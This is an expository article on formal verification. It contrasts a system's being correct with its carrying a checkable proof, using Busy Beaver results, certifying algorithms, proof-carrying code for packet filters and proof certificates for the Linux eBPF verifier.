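# Correctness and Checkable Proofs of Correctness in AI Verification

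## Having a property and being able to show it

Verification is the part of computer science concerned with showing that a program, a chip or an AI model does what it should. It starts from a *specification*, an exact formal statement of the property the system should have. *Object-level correctness* means that the system has this property, whether or not anyone can show it. A sorting program, for instance, is correct in this sense if, for every possible list it receives, it returns a list that is in order and contains the same items.

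Showing that a system has a property becomes a separate problem when the people who rely on the system did not build it. They can take the builder's word, run some tests, or ask for a *certificate*, a finite object such as a formal proof that a third party can check without trusting whoever made it. The *producer* is the untrusted party or program that makes the system and its certificate, and the *checker* is the program that accepts or rejects the certificate. If the checker accepts the certificate, the user no longer needs to trust the producer, but does need to trust the checker and the specification.

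### Four claims that come apart

Someone who calls a system "provably safe" may mean any of four things:

- the system has the property;
- a proof that it has the property exists;
- someone holds such a proof;
- a third party has checked it.

Each claim implies the one above it, provided that the checker works and the proof's axioms are true, but no claim implies the one below it.

Turing machines make good examples because they are small. A Turing machine is an idealised computer with a finite number of states, which moves along an endless tape and reads and writes symbols according to fixed rules. When started on a tape of zeros, it either halts or runs forever. Blanchard, Briggs and colleagues (2025), in *Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value*, worked out which machines with five states and two symbols halt. They did this to find the most steps such a machine can take before halting,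 which is 47,176,870.

Some machines run forever even though a given set of axioms cannot prove that they do. Aaronson, in *The 8000th Busy Beaver number eludes ZF set theory*, describes a machine that halts if and only if there is a contradiction in ZF, the Zermelo–Fraenkel axioms of set theory, which are enough for nearly all of mathematics. Such a machine can go through all ZF proofs one by one and stop if it finds a contradiction. Presumably it never stops. But a ZF proof that it never stops would amount to a ZF proof that ZF is consistent, and Gödel's second incompleteness theorem rules that out unless ZF is inconsistent. Blanchard and colleagues mention a version with 748 states. The bbchallenge wiki's *Logical independence* page now lists a machine with only 230 states for which ZF cannot settle whether it halts. Elliot Glazer found it in October 2026 with the help of ChatGPT. A stronger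 set of axioms can prove that ZF is consistent, though the same question then arises about the stronger set, so "a proof exists" always means that a proof exists in some particular system.

A proof can also exist while nobody has it. In 1989, Heiner Marxen and Jürgen Buntrock found a five-state Turing machine that halts after 47,176,870 steps. No other five-state machine halts after more steps, and a proof of that already existed in 1989, in the sense that the factors of a large number exist before anyone finds them. Allen Brady, who had settled the four-state case, predicted in 1990 that the five-state value would never be proved. This was a reasonable guess, since one of the machines that a proof had to show never halts falls into a loop only after more than 5.41 × 10^51 steps.

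Having a proof is also different from having it checked. Brady's 1983 proof for the four-state problem left a few machines over at the end. Brady read through long printouts of their behaviour and concluded "to the author's satisfaction" that none of them would ever stop, which gives a reader little to check. In 2003, Georgi Georgiev published a program for the five-state problem that by his account left 43 machines open, but it consisted of about 6,000 lines of undocumented Pascal. Joachim Hertel reported in 2008 that proofs by hand had settled 900 further machines, but as far as Blanchard and colleagues know, those proofs were never published. The claims may still have been right. Brady's value was correct, and a simplified and improved form of Georgiev's main technique later settled more than 99.87% of the five-state machines that remained after the simple loops were excluded.

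The third-party check came in 2024, when a contributor to the online project bbchallenge known as mxdys released a proof in Coq (since renamed Rocq). Coq is a *proof assistant*, a program for writing formal proofs and checking them step by step. The proof covers 181,385,789 machines. Anyone can rerun the check and accept the result without knowing who mxdys is.

### A program that justifies its answers

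Certificates do not have to be long formal proofs. *Certifying Algorithms* (McConnell, Mehlhorn and colleagues, 2010) collects programs that return each answer with a witness, which is evidence that lets the user see that the answer is right. Its introductory example uses a graph, which is a set of points, called vertices, with lines, called edges, joining some pairs of them. The problem is to decide whether one can colour every vertex red or green so that each edge joins a red vertex to a green one.

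An ordinary program that tests whether a graph can be coloured with two colours returns only yes or no, so the user cannot tell a correct answer from one caused by a bug. When the answer is yes, a certifying program returns a colouring, and the user checks that the two ends of every edge have different colours. When the answer is no, it returns a cycle with an odd number of edges. The user checks that every edge in the cycle belongs to the graph, that the cycle returns to where it began, and that the number of edges is odd. An odd cycle rules out any two-colouring because the colours have to alternate along it, so after an odd number of edges the starting vertex would need both colours.

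The program finds its evidence like this:

1. Pick any vertex as the root and colour it red.
2. Take a coloured vertex whose neighbours have not had their turn yet. Give each uncoloured neighbour the opposite colour, and record which vertex it got its colour from. Go on until there are no such vertices left. (If the graph falls into separate parts, do the same in each part.)
3. Go through all the edges. If every edge joins red to green, return the colouring. If some edge joins two vertices u and v of the same colour, follow the records back from u to the root and from v to the root, and return the two paths together with the edge between u and v.

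Colours alternate along both paths to the root. Since u and v have the same colour, the paths are either both even or both odd in length, so together they have an even number of edges. The edge between u and v makes the total odd. If the paths share a last stretch before the root, the chain covers that stretch twice, and dropping both copies removes an even number of edges, so the number left is still odd.

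Suppose a graph has six vertices, with a–b–c–d–e–a forming a ring and r attached to a. The program starts at r and colours it red, then colours a green, b and e red, and c and d green. The edge c–d now joins two green vertices. The paths from c and d back to r are c–b–a–r and d–e–a–r. Together with c–d, they have seven edges, counting a–r twice because both paths use it. Removing a–r from both paths leaves the five edges of the ring, which are the certificate.

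A user can accept that ring without understanding the procedure that found it or knowing the theorem that every graph without a two-colouring contains an odd cycle. The theorem matters to the producer because it guarantees that there is always an odd cycle to present. A checker is *sound* if it never accepts a certificate for a false claim. A method is *complete* if it can certify every system that has the property. Soundness protects the user, while an incomplete method can leave the producer with a correct system and no certificate for it. Either property is easy to achieve without the other (a checker that rejects everything is sound), but the two-colouring method has both.

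A complete log of the program's run is easy to check, but it shows that the answer is right only to someone who already believes that the program is correct. McConnell and colleagues therefore require both a simple check and a simple argument that an answer is right if its witness passes the check. They admit that "simple" has no exact definition here and is partly a matter of taste.

In 1991, Kurt Mehlhorn and Stefan Näher's library of algorithms, LEDA, already included a test for whether a graph is planar, meaning that it can be drawn without any edges crossing. The algorithm was well known and correct, but in 1993 a researcher sent them a graph that the program had declared non-planar, along with a drawing of it in which no edges crossed. They took some days to find the mistake. They concluded that a program ought to justify its answers, and rewrote the test so that it did. The later version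 of the planarity module has about 900 lines, and its checkers have 130.

An accepted witness shows that one answer is correct. The program may still fail on the next graph, or someone may have tampered with it, but this doesn't matter to a user who checks every answer. Checking each answer is enough for a graph colouring, but it is less useful when a single bad output can cause harm or when nobody is there to check. People then want a guarantee about the program itself. McConnell and colleagues show that a formal proof of a program's correctness can also help certify individual answers, because the program text, the proof and a log of the run can together serve as a witness for each one. They do not recommend this in practice, but they note its similarity to proof-carrying code, in which a program comes with a proof that it is safe to run.

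### Why a flaw is easier to show than safety

The difficulty with a guarantee about the whole program lies in its logical form, which Kang and Kim (2026), in *Safety Is Π1, Provability Is Σ1*, set out. Let Viol(P, x, s) mean that program P, run on input x for s steps, has violated the specification. Anyone can find out whether this holds by running P for s steps and looking. The program is unsafe if

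∃x ∃s Viol(P, x, s),

in words: there is an input and a number of steps at which a violation occurs. It is safe if

∀x ∀s ¬Viol(P, x, s),

which says that for every input and every number of steps there is no violation. Logicians call a "there is" statement of this kind existential, or Σ1, and a "for every" statement universal, or Π1.

An input that makes a program behave harmfully proves that the program is unsafe. The input is the certificate, and running the program on it is the check. Safety is a claim about every input, so a passed test proves it only for the input tested, and a program that has passed many tests may still fail the next one.

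Kang and Kim grant that real computers are finite, so one could in principle check every case, and that such an exhaustive check would count as a proof. But a machine with n bits of memory has up to 2^n states. Barendregt (2007), in *Proofs of Correctness in Mathematics and Industry*, gives the example of a panel of 17 by 17 switches, which has about 10^87 positions, far too many to check in practice.

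A universal statement can still have a short certificate. For example, "this graph has no two-colouring" means that every possible colouring fails. A graph with a hundred vertices has 2^100 possible colourings, but a single odd cycle of perhaps five edges proves that none of them works. The question is whether every safe program has a similarly short certificate of its safety.

### What undecidability rules out

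A machine can have a property that a given method cannot show. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can tell, for every machine, whether it will halt. A machine that halts has a certificate, namely its run up to the last step. Suppose that every machine that runs forever also had a certificate, and that a mechanical check accepted these certificates but accepted none for a machine that halts. Then we could decide whether any machine halts by searching for both kinds of certificate side by side, because one of the searches would have to succeed. Turing showed that this is impossible, so a method with a sound checker for the claim "this machine runs forever" must be incomplete.

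The same goes for safety. Given a program Q that does something harmful and any Turing machine M, we can build a new program that simulates M and then runs Q if M halts. As long as the simulation is harmless and does not interfere with Q, the new program is unsafe exactly when M halts. A procedure that sorted all programs into safe and unsafe would therefore solve the halting problem too.

The theorem rules out a single procedure for all programs, but it doesn't rule out proving that a particular program is safe. For example, *Turing machines deciders, part I* (Blanchard, Deka and colleagues, 2025) studies five-state machines using "deciders", programs that take a Turing machine and return HALT, NONHALT or UNKNOWN. Because a decider can return UNKNOWN, it can be sound without being complete. No decider works for all machines, yet a sequence of them settled all but 13 of the 181,385,789 cases,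 and those 13 got proofs of their own. Nobody had designed these machines to be easy to analyse, whereas an engineer can choose to write a program whose safety has a proof, as Kang and Kim recommend doing before deployment. Some safe programs will still have no proof in a given system of axioms, as the ZF machine shows.

A better search does not remove the limit either, which matters now that AI models do much of the searching. Kang and Kim consider a loop in which a proposer, which could be a model trained on every proof ever written, suggests candidates and a checker tests them until a computable budget runs out. The loop is right whenever it reports finding one, but if the underlying question is undecidable, its reports that none exists are wrong in infinitely many cases. If there were only finitely many wrong answers, one could list them in a table, and the loop and the table together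 would decide the question. A stronger model finds more proofs and more flaws within the same budget, but its failure to find a flaw still does not prove that there is none.

### Covering every run with an invariant

A finite proof of safety must cover infinitely many runs, so it can't check them one at a time. The usual method is to find an *invariant*, a property of the program's state that holds at the start and that every step preserves. If the invariant also rules out every violation, the program is safe.

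Suppose a program stores one whole number, which is 0 at the start. At every step it reads an input k, which may be any whole number, and adds 2k to the number it has stored. Harm occurs if the stored number is ever 7. The invariant is "the stored number is even":

1. It holds at the start, because 0 is even.
2. Every step preserves it, because an even number plus 2k is even.
3. It excludes harm, because 7 is odd.

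By induction on the number of steps, no sequence of inputs of any length leads to 7. Each line of the proof is about one state or one step, and a reader can check it against the program's text without running the program.

Proving the safety condition, "the stored number is not 7", requires a stronger property. The condition is true of every state the program can reach, but it fails on line 2 because a stored 5 satisfies it and the input 1 turns that 5 into 7. The program never stores 5, but the condition does not rule 5 out. For real programs, finding a property that works can take a great deal of ingenuity or computing time, while checking it afterwards is routine. An invariant is therefore a natural thing for an untrusted producer to supply.

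Almost all the deciders in the five-state proof work this way. For a machine that seems to run forever, they look for a set of configurations (the state, the tape's contents and the position on it) that includes every configuration the machine visits. Blanchard and colleagues require that the set contain no halting configuration and that no step lead out of it. This is the same argument as the three lines above, and a computer applies it to millions of machines.

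### Keeping the checker small

Anyone who accepts a certificate still relies on a *trusted base*, which is everything that must be correct for the certificate to guarantee its claim. For proof-carrying code, *A Trustworthy Proof Checker* (Appel, Michael and colleagues) lists three parts: the logic that expresses the statements and proofs, the formal definition of safety, and the checker. The tool that found the proof is not part of the trusted base, even if it is large and unreliable. The logic and the checker can also fail independently. A checker may correctly apply the rules of an inconsistent logic, or a buggy checker may accept invalid proofs in a sound logic.

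A checker can be much smaller than the tools that find proofs because its task is much easier. It only has to see whether each step follows one of a small number of rules. Barendregt and Wiedijk note in *The Challenge of Computer Mathematics* that provability is undecidable, but whether a given text is a proof of a given statement is decidable. N. G. de Bruijn, the Dutch mathematician behind Automath, one of the earliest proof-checking systems, drew the practical conclusion that a small, simple program should be able to check the proofs. This is now called the *de Bruijn criterion*. In Barendregt's version, the program should be small enough for a human to verify its code by hand. Barendregt and Wiedijk stress that someone who doubts a result should be able to check the formal proof independently, with a checker of their own.

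Some respected proof assistants do not produce a certificate that others can check. Paulson (2022), in *The de Bruijn criterion vs the LCF architecture*, describes the alternative that Robin Milner devised in the 1970s, when complete proofs easily filled a computer's memory. Milner's system performed every step of a proof but kept only the theorem. Only a protected core, the *proof kernel*, could create theorems, and it did so strictly by the rules of the logic. This also keeps the trusted code small, but it leaves no certificate, so a sceptic has to trust that particular kernel. Paulson is not much impressed by the de Bruijn criterion, since to a doubtful mathematician an independent checker is still "a great heap of computer code". He argues that people should also be able to read the formal proofs themselves.

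The criterion is somewhat harder to meet when proofs contain large computations. The five-state proof runs programs inside Coq, so a checker for it has to execute them correctly as well as recognise logical rules. Barendregt and Wiedijk accept this extra burden, arguing that the basic steps of computation are simple. That seems fair, but a checker that executes the programs quickly is unlikely to be simple enough for a person to read in an afternoon.

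A small checker also doesn't ensure that the definition of safety, or any other specification, is correct. Paulson considers the definitions and the statement of the theorem the most important concern that remains after a complete check, because the proof means nothing if they are wrong. For example, McConnell and colleagues warn that a checker for sorting must check both that the output is in order and that it contains the same items as the input. Without the second condition, a program that always returns an empty list would pass.

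## Proof-carrying code for packet filters

An operating system's kernel (unrelated to the proof kernels above) is the core program that controls the machine and can read or write all of its memory. Applications run outside the kernel, and moving data and control between them and the kernel takes time. A *packet filter* is a small routine that checks whether each packet arriving from the network should go to a particular application. Most applications need only a small fraction of the packets, so running the filter inside the kernel is much faster than passing every packet to the application. But the filter comes from an untrusted source, and a single bad write inside the kernel can corrupt any part of the machine's memory.

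The standard solution in the 1990s was for the kernel to supervise the filter as it ran and check each memory access. Necula and Lee (1996), in *Safe Kernel Extensions Without Run-Time Checking*, proposed that the producer should attach a proof that the code is safe, which the kernel would check once. They called the result *proof-carrying code*. It works like this:

1. The host (here, the kernel) publishes a *safety policy*, which defines what the code may do.
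2. A program called a *verification-condition generator* goes through the machine code and computes a logical formula, the *verification condition*, which is true only if the code obeys the policy.
3. The producer proves the formula and sends the code and the proof together.
4. The host computes the formula again from the code it has received, and checks that the attached proof is a proof of that formula.
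5. If the check succeeds, the host runs the code as often as it likes, without run-time checks.

The policy consists of the generator, the axioms and rules that a proof may use, and a *precondition*, a condition the host guarantees will be true whenever it calls the code.

### From code to formula to proof

Necula and Lee defined safety using an imaginary machine that behaves like the DEC Alpha, the processor they used, except that it tests every memory access first. Before a read it checks rd(a), which means "the code may read address a", and before a write it checks wr(a), which means "the code may write to address a". If a test fails, the machine gets stuck. Code is safe if the machine never gets stuck running it from any state that satisfies the precondition. The real processor doesn't make these tests, but if the proof shows that they would all succeed, the code behaves the same without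 them.

In their example, the kernel keeps a table in which each process has an entry of two words, a tag and a data word. A process can install code that works on its own entry. The code may read both words, but it may write to the data word only if the tag is not zero. When the kernel calls the code, register r0 holds the address of the tag, and the data word is 8 bytes further on. With mem[a] for the contents of address a, the precondition is

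rd(r0) ∧ rd(r0 + 8) ∧ (mem[r0] ≠ 0 ⇒ wr(r0 + 8)),

together with the condition that r0 holds a valid 64-bit number.

The program below adds 1 to the data word if that change is allowed. The generator works upwards from the last line, computing what must be true before each instruction.

| Line | Instruction | What must be true before it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | r1 := r0 + 8 | rd(r0 + 8) ∧ rd(r0 + 8 − 8) ∧ (mem[r0 + 8 − 8] ≠ 0 ⇒ wr(r0 + 8)) |
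| 2 | r0 := mem[r0 + 8] | rd(r0 + 8) ∧ rd(r1 − 8) ∧ (mem[r1 − 8] ≠ 0 ⇒ wr(r1)) |
| 3 | r2 := mem[r1 − 8] | rd(r1 − 8) ∧ (mem[r1 − 8] ≠ 0 ⇒ wr(r1)) |
| 4 | r0 := r0 + 1 | r2 ≠ 0 ⇒ wr(r1) |
| 5 | if r2 = 0, go to line 7 | r2 ≠ 0 ⇒ wr(r1) |
| 6 | mem[r1] := r0 | wr(r1) |
| 7 | return | nothing |

Line 7 has no requirement because this policy places no condition on the final state. Line 6 writes to the address in r1, so it requires wr(r1). Line 5 reaches line 6 only when r2 is not zero, so wr(r1) is required only in that case. When an instruction changes a register, the generator replaces that register with its new value in the condition for the next line. At line 3, for example, r2 becomes mem[r1 − 8], and the read adds the requirement rd(r1 − 8). At line 1, r1 becomes r0 + 8. The verification condition is that, for all register values and memory contents, the precondition implies the condition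 for line 1.

The proof takes three steps:

1. rd(r0 + 8) is part of the precondition.
2. r0 + 8 − 8 equals r0, so rd(r0 + 8 − 8) follows from rd(r0). Arithmetic on this processor wraps round at 2^64, so the rule for cancelling the two 8s applies only if r0 is a valid 64-bit number, which the precondition includes.
3. Suppose that mem[r0 + 8 − 8] is not zero. By the same equation, mem[r0] is not zero, and the precondition then gives wr(r0 + 8).

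Necula and Lee wrote the program in a deliberately awkward way, reusing r0 for the data and loading the data word before looking at the tag, as a programmer might for speed. Their prover still found the proof automatically. They encoded formulas and proofs in LF, a small typed language for describing logics, in which a proof is an expression whose type is the statement it proves. The host checks a proof by computing the expression's type and comparing it with the formula. Their checker, about five pages of C, checked this proof in 1.4 milliseconds.

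### What happens if someone tampers

Suppose an attacker intercepts the package and deletes line 5, so that the code always writes to the data word. The host computes the formula from the code it receives, and the last part is now wr(r0 + 8) with no condition. The old proof does not prove this, and no other proof can, because the precondition allows the tag to be zero. If the attacker alters the proof instead, the result is either an invalid proof or a proof of some other formula, and the host rejects both. An attacker could also change both the code and the proof so that they match, but then the new code would also be safe.

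Some changes pass the check. If the attacker changes line 4 to add 2 instead of 1, the formula stays the same because the condition for line 5 does not contain r0. The old proof still passes, and the code still writes only where it is allowed to, but it writes the wrong number. Necula and Lee describe any tampering as "either detected or harmless". The same sentence in Necula's *Proof-Carrying Code* continues "with respect to the safety policy", which is more accurate.

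Unlike the proof check, a digital signature would catch the changed line 4, because it shows that the code is what the signer signed. But it doesn't show that the code is safe. As Necula and Lee point out, someone can sign an unsafe program just as easily as a safe one.

### The packet-filter experiment

For their main experiment, Necula and Lee copied the safety rules of the BSD Packet Filter (BPF), a widely used system in which the kernel interprets filters written in a restricted language. A filter may read the packet and a 16-byte scratch area, and may write only to the scratch area. It must not change certain registers. All its branches must go forward, so it cannot loop and always finishes.

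They wrote four filters in hand-tuned assembly language:

| Filter accepts | Instructions | Code and proof (bytes) | Checking time (ms) |
|---|---|---|---|
| all IP packets | 8 | 385 | 0.78 |
| IP packets from one network | 15 | 516 | 1.07 |
| IP or ARP packets between two networks | 47 | 1,024 | 2.35 |
| TCP packets for one port | 28 | 814 | 1.71 |

The proofs were about three times the size of the code. Finding one took 5 to 10 seconds with a theorem prover that Necula and Lee call "admittedly a toy". Sometimes the prover got stuck and the programmer had to add a new fact about arithmetic, such as that a number greater than 0 is also at least 0. This was easy, and after a while the prover needed little help. But the host has to trust every axiom that a proof uses, and Necula later admitted that he had chosen the arithmetic rules "a bit haphazardly", adding more as the need arose.

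The speed test used a recording of 200,000 packets from a busy network at Carnegie Mellon University. The certified filters ran about ten times as fast as the BPF versions, about twice as fast as filters written in the safe part of the Modula-3 language, and about 25% faster than filters protected by *software fault isolation*, which inserts a run-time check at each memory access. Checking the proof delays the start, so the filter for TCP packets needed 1,200 packets to catch up with BPF, 10,500 with Modula-3 and 28,000 with fault isolation. The network carried roughly 1,000 packets per second, so even catching up with fault isolation took less than half a minute.

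The tenfold gain is probably the least informative of these figures, because much of it comes from running machine code instead of an interpreter. Necula and Lee note that other researchers were already compiling packet filters, though compiling adds startup overhead. Fault isolation also runs machine code, so the 25% figure is closer to the time spent on run-time checks. Even then, the filters didn't follow quite the same rules, because Necula and Lee let the fault-isolated ones read anywhere in the 2,048-byte block containing the packet.

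The ban on loops also made the proofs much easier to find. A loop needs an invariant, as in the even-number example earlier, and Necula and Lee's prover could not find invariants, so when they certified a checksum routine with a loop, they wrote the invariant by hand and shipped it with the code. The routine had 39 instructions and ran twice as fast as the operating system's own C version. Its package was 1,610 bytes, and the host checked the proof in 3.6 milliseconds. They considered finding invariants the main obstacle to automating the method for general programs.

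### The trusted parts outside the checker

A five-page checker is easy to trust, but the host also relies on the formula generator. If the generator has a bug, the host may accept a valid proof of the wrong formula. The generator needs only a handful of rules for the seven-line program above, but for real programs it has to handle a full instruction set, function calls, parameters and results. The generator in a later commercial system for Java programs had 23,000 lines of C (Appel, 2001, *Foundational Proof-Carrying Code*).

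The typing rules are the other large item. Programs that use data structures need facts such as "if x is the address of a pair, the code may read both parts of the pair". In the original method these rules are part of the policy, so the host accepts them as axioms. A wrong rule, such as one that let the code read a third word of a pair, would allow valid proofs for unsafe programs. Necula proved that the generator and rules in *Proof-Carrying Code* are sound, but only on paper and for a small system. According to Appel and colleagues, a full-scale system has about a thousand fairly complex typing rules, and nobody had produced a machine-checked proof that such rules are sound, or a proof of any kind for a full-scale system.

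### Describing the processor in logic

Appel's answer was to remove both items from the trusted base. In *foundational* proof-carrying code, the host trusts a general-purpose logic, a definition of the processor written in that logic, and a definition of safety. A state of the processor is a pair (r, m), where r gives the contents of every register and m the contents of memory. Each instruction is a relation between the state before it and the state after it. The instruction that loads register i from the address in register j plus a constant c, for example, leads from (r, m) to (r′, m′) if

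r′(i) = m(r(j) + c) ∧ readable(r(j) + c) ∧ (∀x ≠ i. r′(x) = r(x)) ∧ m′ = m.

In words, if the policy permits reading the address, register i receives the contents of that address and nothing else changes. Otherwise, no next state exists, even though the real processor would continue. A program is safe if, wherever it is loaded in memory, every state it can reach has a next state.

The producer then proves a statement about the numbers that make up the machine code, such as safe(8420; 2837; 2938; 2384). The host no longer needs a program to translate the code into a formula. The typing rules are still useful for finding proofs, but they are now lemmas that the producer has to prove from the logic and the definition of the processor. A producer can also invent a new type system without asking the host to trust it.

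The work still has to be done. By 2001, Appel's group had about thirty thousand lines of machine-checked proofs, and the rules for data that a program can modify had delayed the group for over a year.

Appel and colleagues then built the smallest useful checker they could, for programs on the Sparc processor. The whole trusted base has 2,668 lines:

| Part | Lines |
|---|---|
| **Specification, written in logic** | **1,865** |
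| What each Sparc instruction does | 1,005 |
| Which numbers encode which instructions | 460 |
| Arithmetic | 160 |
| Rules of the logic | 135 |
| Definition of safety | 105 |
| **Checker, written in C** | **803** |
| Reading the specification (parser) | 428 |
| Checking types and comparing expressions | 167 |
| Storing proofs as graphs | 111 |
| Main program, input and error messages | 97 |

The code that checks proofs is 278 lines long, including the type checker and the code that stores proofs. The parser lets people read the specification. Without it, the specification would have to be built into the checker as a graph of 22,270 nodes, which nobody could read and trust. The checker uses no software libraries, because an attacker might exploit a bug in one. It compiles to about 3,900 machine instructions, few enough for a determined person to inspect.

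Appel and colleagues put the trusted base of the commercial Java system at 36,000 lines, and those of ordinary Java systems at 50,000 to 200,000. They also cite a finding that early web browsers with Java had about one security-relevant bug per 3,000 lines. At that rate, the 36,000 lines would contain about twelve such bugs and their own trusted base perhaps one, though a rate measured on browsers is only a rough guide to bugs in definitions written in logic.

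In foundational proof-carrying code, Appel and colleagues removed the formula generator and the typing rules from the trusted base, but they still count the proof checker and the rules of the safety logic as part of it. *Keel* (2026), part of a recent revival of proof-carrying code in the Linux kernel, overstates the change by describing the checker and the logic's rules as removed.

More than half of what remains is a description of the Sparc. Omitting an instruction from it does no harm, because the policy treats missing instructions as illegal, but describing one wrongly could allow a valid proof for an unsafe program. A second, independent checker that used the same description would not catch the mistake. Appel and colleagues suggest turning the description into a simulator and comparing its runs with those of a real machine, though like any testing, this could miss errors.

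Checking also became slower. Appel and colleagues' sample proof, a library of lemmas about Sparc programs, has 287,285 lines, and the checker took 9.4 seconds to check it on a 1 GHz computer, compared with 1 to 3 milliseconds for a packet filter in 1996. But a host could check such a library once and use it for many programs. They planned to do this, which would add 366 lines of trusted code.

### Safe filters that do the wrong thing

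Neither version of the method certifies that a packet filter picks the right packets. The 1996 policy sets no condition on the final state, so a filter consisting of a single return instruction would pass with a trivial proof.

A subtler mistake would also pass the safety check. The filter for TCP packets has to calculate where the port number is, because the header before it varies in length. It takes the 64-bit word that starts 8 bytes into the packet, shifts it right by 46 places, keeps four of the bits and adds 16. Necula and Lee derived this by hand from a longer expression. If they had shifted by 45 places, the filter would have looked for the port in the wrong place, but the producer could have proved it safe in the same way. The precondition doesn't restrict a packet's contents, so the safety proof has to cover all sixteen values that the four bits can give, and the wrong shift gives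 the same sixteen values.

A stricter policy could close this gap. Necula and Lee mention a policy that would require code to release a lock before it returns, and a host could also require a filter to accept exactly the packets that meet a formal description. But somebody would have to write that description for each filter, and for the simplest filter, which compares one 16-bit field with a fixed value, the description would more or less repeat the filter.

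The policy can also be wrong, or too weak for what the host needs. The imaginary machine leaves out the processor's cache and timing, which Necula and Lee considered irrelevant for packet filters, so a filter that leaked information through its running time would count as safe. They also certified the fault-isolated filters under the looser rule about 2,048-byte blocks. Those proofs are valid, but a filter that follows the looser rule could still read past the end of its packet. The kernel must also meet the precondition, which includes a minimum packet length of 64 bytes, the minimum on an Ethernet network. If the kernel passed along a shorter packet, a filter with a valid proof could read memory outside the packet.

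## Proof certificates in the Linux kernel

eBPF, the much more powerful successor to the BSD Packet Filter, lets users load small programs of their own into the Linux kernel, for example to handle network traffic. As in 1996, a faulty program could corrupt the whole machine, but eBPF programs normally arrive without a proof, so the kernel has to check their safety itself. Its *analyser*, which kernel developers call the eBPF verifier, explores the paths a program can take and checks that the program uses only the memory it is allowed to use and always finishes. If the program passes, the kernel compiles it to machine code and runs it.

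The analyser cannot track every possible value, so it approximates each register by recording the smallest and largest number it might hold and which of its bits are certainly 0 or certainly 1. This description must cover every value that can occur, but it may also cover values that can't. If any value in the description would be unsafe, the analyser rejects the program. It is therefore incomplete even when it works as intended, because it rejects some programs that are correct at the object level.

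Fink (2026) points out in *Proof-Carrying Verification for eBPF* that this design spares the kernel from trusting the compiler or anything else outside it. However, the compiler may already have established why a program is safe, and it cannot pass that reason to the kernel, which must find it again or reject the program. When the kernel rejects working code, programmers rewrite it by trial and error until it passes.

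### Two writes into one buffer

*Keel*, by Yalu Cai, Tung-Che Chang and Santosh Nagarakatte of Rutgers University, gives an example of a safe program that the analyser rejects. The program stores two stack traces, which are records of the function calls in progress, in an 800-byte buffer. The first call writes at most 800 bytes and returns the number it wrote, u. If there is an error, it returns a negative number and the program stops. The second call starts at byte u and may write at most 800 − u bytes, so it ends at byte u + (800 − u) = 800 at the latest.

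The analyser records that u lies between 0 and 800. From this it computes a range of 0 to 800 for both the starting point and the length of the second write. Adding the two ranges gives an end point between 0 and 1600, so it rejects the program. The write could reach byte 1600 only if u were 800 in the starting point and 0 in the length.

The analyser can't record that the start and the maximum length always add up to 800, because it describes each register separately. Analyses that track relations between registers are slower and would add a good deal of code to the kernel, all of which would have to be correct.

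### Refuting the failed check

A certificate can supply the missing fact. Let P be the condition for reaching the second write, and let C be the check that the analyser could not confirm. The kernel builds the formula

φ = P ∧ ¬C,

which means "the program takes this path and the check fails". If no values make φ true, the check succeeds every time the program gets there. In the example,

φ = (0 ≤ u ≤ 800) ∧ (t > 800), where t = o + (800 − u).

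Here t is the end of the second write and o is its starting byte. The value of o equals u, but u has 32 bits and eBPF pointers have 64, so the kernel's expression for o widens u to 64 bits, adds zero and cuts the result back to 32 bits.

One could refute this φ by trying all 801 values of u, but not a formula with several unknown 64-bit numbers. The work goes instead to cvc5, an *SMT solver*, which is a program that searches for values that make a formula true and can produce a proof if there are none. Its certificate for the example has 33 steps and takes up 852 bytes:

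| Steps | What they show |
|---|---|
| 0–2 | 800 < 800 is false, and u + (800 − u) = 800 |
| 3–22 | o = u, because widening u and cutting it back changes nothing |
| 23–24 | t = 800 |
| 25–29 | t > 800 is false |
| 30–31 | if φ is true, then t > 800 |
| 32 | contradiction |

Each step names one of 50 rules and the earlier steps it relies on. The checker reads through the steps once and confirms that each rule applies. Most of this proof deals with converting between 32 and 64 bits, which a person would hardly think about.

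### Proofs on demand

The solver runs in *user space*, the part of the system outside the kernel, and the kernel does not trust it. Hao Sun and Zhendong Su's *eBPF Certificate Framework* (BCF) connects the two. Sun (2025), proposing it to the kernel's developers in *bpf: Introduce proof-based verifier enhancement*, describes the process like this:

1. When a check fails, the analyser works backwards to find the stretch of the path that matters for it.
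2. It goes through that stretch again, this time recording each calculation exactly instead of approximating its result.
3. It builds φ from these records, pauses, and sends φ to user space.
4. The solver looks for a proof that φ is impossible, and user space sends the proof back.
5. The kernel checks the proof, corrects its description of the registers and continues.

Solvers of this kind have more than 500,000 lines of code, while BCF's checker has about 5,000.

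Sun's example uses a proof to rule out a whole path. A program shifts a 32-bit number right by 31 places, which copies the sign bit into every position and leaves either 0 or −1. A bitwise AND with −134 then gives either 0 or −134. The program takes a later branch only if the result is −136, which never happens. The analyser records that the bits are unknown after the shift but not that they are all equal, so it follows the branch, finds an instruction that reads an empty register, and rejects the program. cvc5's proof that the branch is impossible has 715 steps. Proofs in Sun's tests ranged from 168 bytes to 8.4 MB, and the kernel checked the largest in about three seconds.

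Necula and Lee's kernel required a proof for every program, while BCF requires one only when the analyser cannot proceed. This keeps the certificates small. An earlier project, described in *A proof-carrying approach to building correct and flexible BPF verifiers* (Nelson, Wang and Torlak, 2021), used general-purpose proofs. According to *Keel*, these proofs were very large, and the team abandoned the project.

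With BCF, the kernel accepted 403 (79%) of 512 programs that it had previously rejected. That is a large gain on these programs, but Sun had collected them because the analyser rejected them, so the result doesn't show how often eBPF users run into the problem. It is also unclear how many different problems the 512 programs represent. The kernel developer Alexei Starovoitov, who had looked through many of the failures, wrote that lots of them were similar. Sun (2025) replied that the full collection had 1,588 files, many compiled from the same source with different settings, and that the 512 were those for which the analyser's log showed different amounts of work. Programs that differ in this way can still fail for the same reason.

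*Proof-Carrying BPF*, a 2026 project by Cai and Nagarakatte, produces the certificates in advance. The compiler runs a copy of the kernel's analyser, finds where it could not complete a proof by itself, uses cvc5 to prove those cases and stores the proofs in the program file. The machine that loads the program then needs no solver. The drawback is presumably that the copy must be updated to match the real analyser, since a certificate is useless if the kernel no longer needs a proof of that formula. *Keel* credits BCF and Proof-Carrying BPF together with thousands of newly accepted programs and gives no separate figure for Proof-Carrying BPF. BCF accounts for 403 of them by Sun's count, or 1,226 counting every compiled file.

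### Thirteen bugs in the checker

Sun argued that the checker would be easy to maintain, despite its 5,000 lines, because its rules are independent. A developer can understand one rule without knowing the rest, and adding a rule does not break the others. This is a fair point about maintenance, but it is less reassuring about security, because one unsound rule makes the whole checker unsound. If that rule proves a single false statement, the sound rules can derive a contradiction from it, and a contradiction "refutes" any φ, including one that describes a real memory error.

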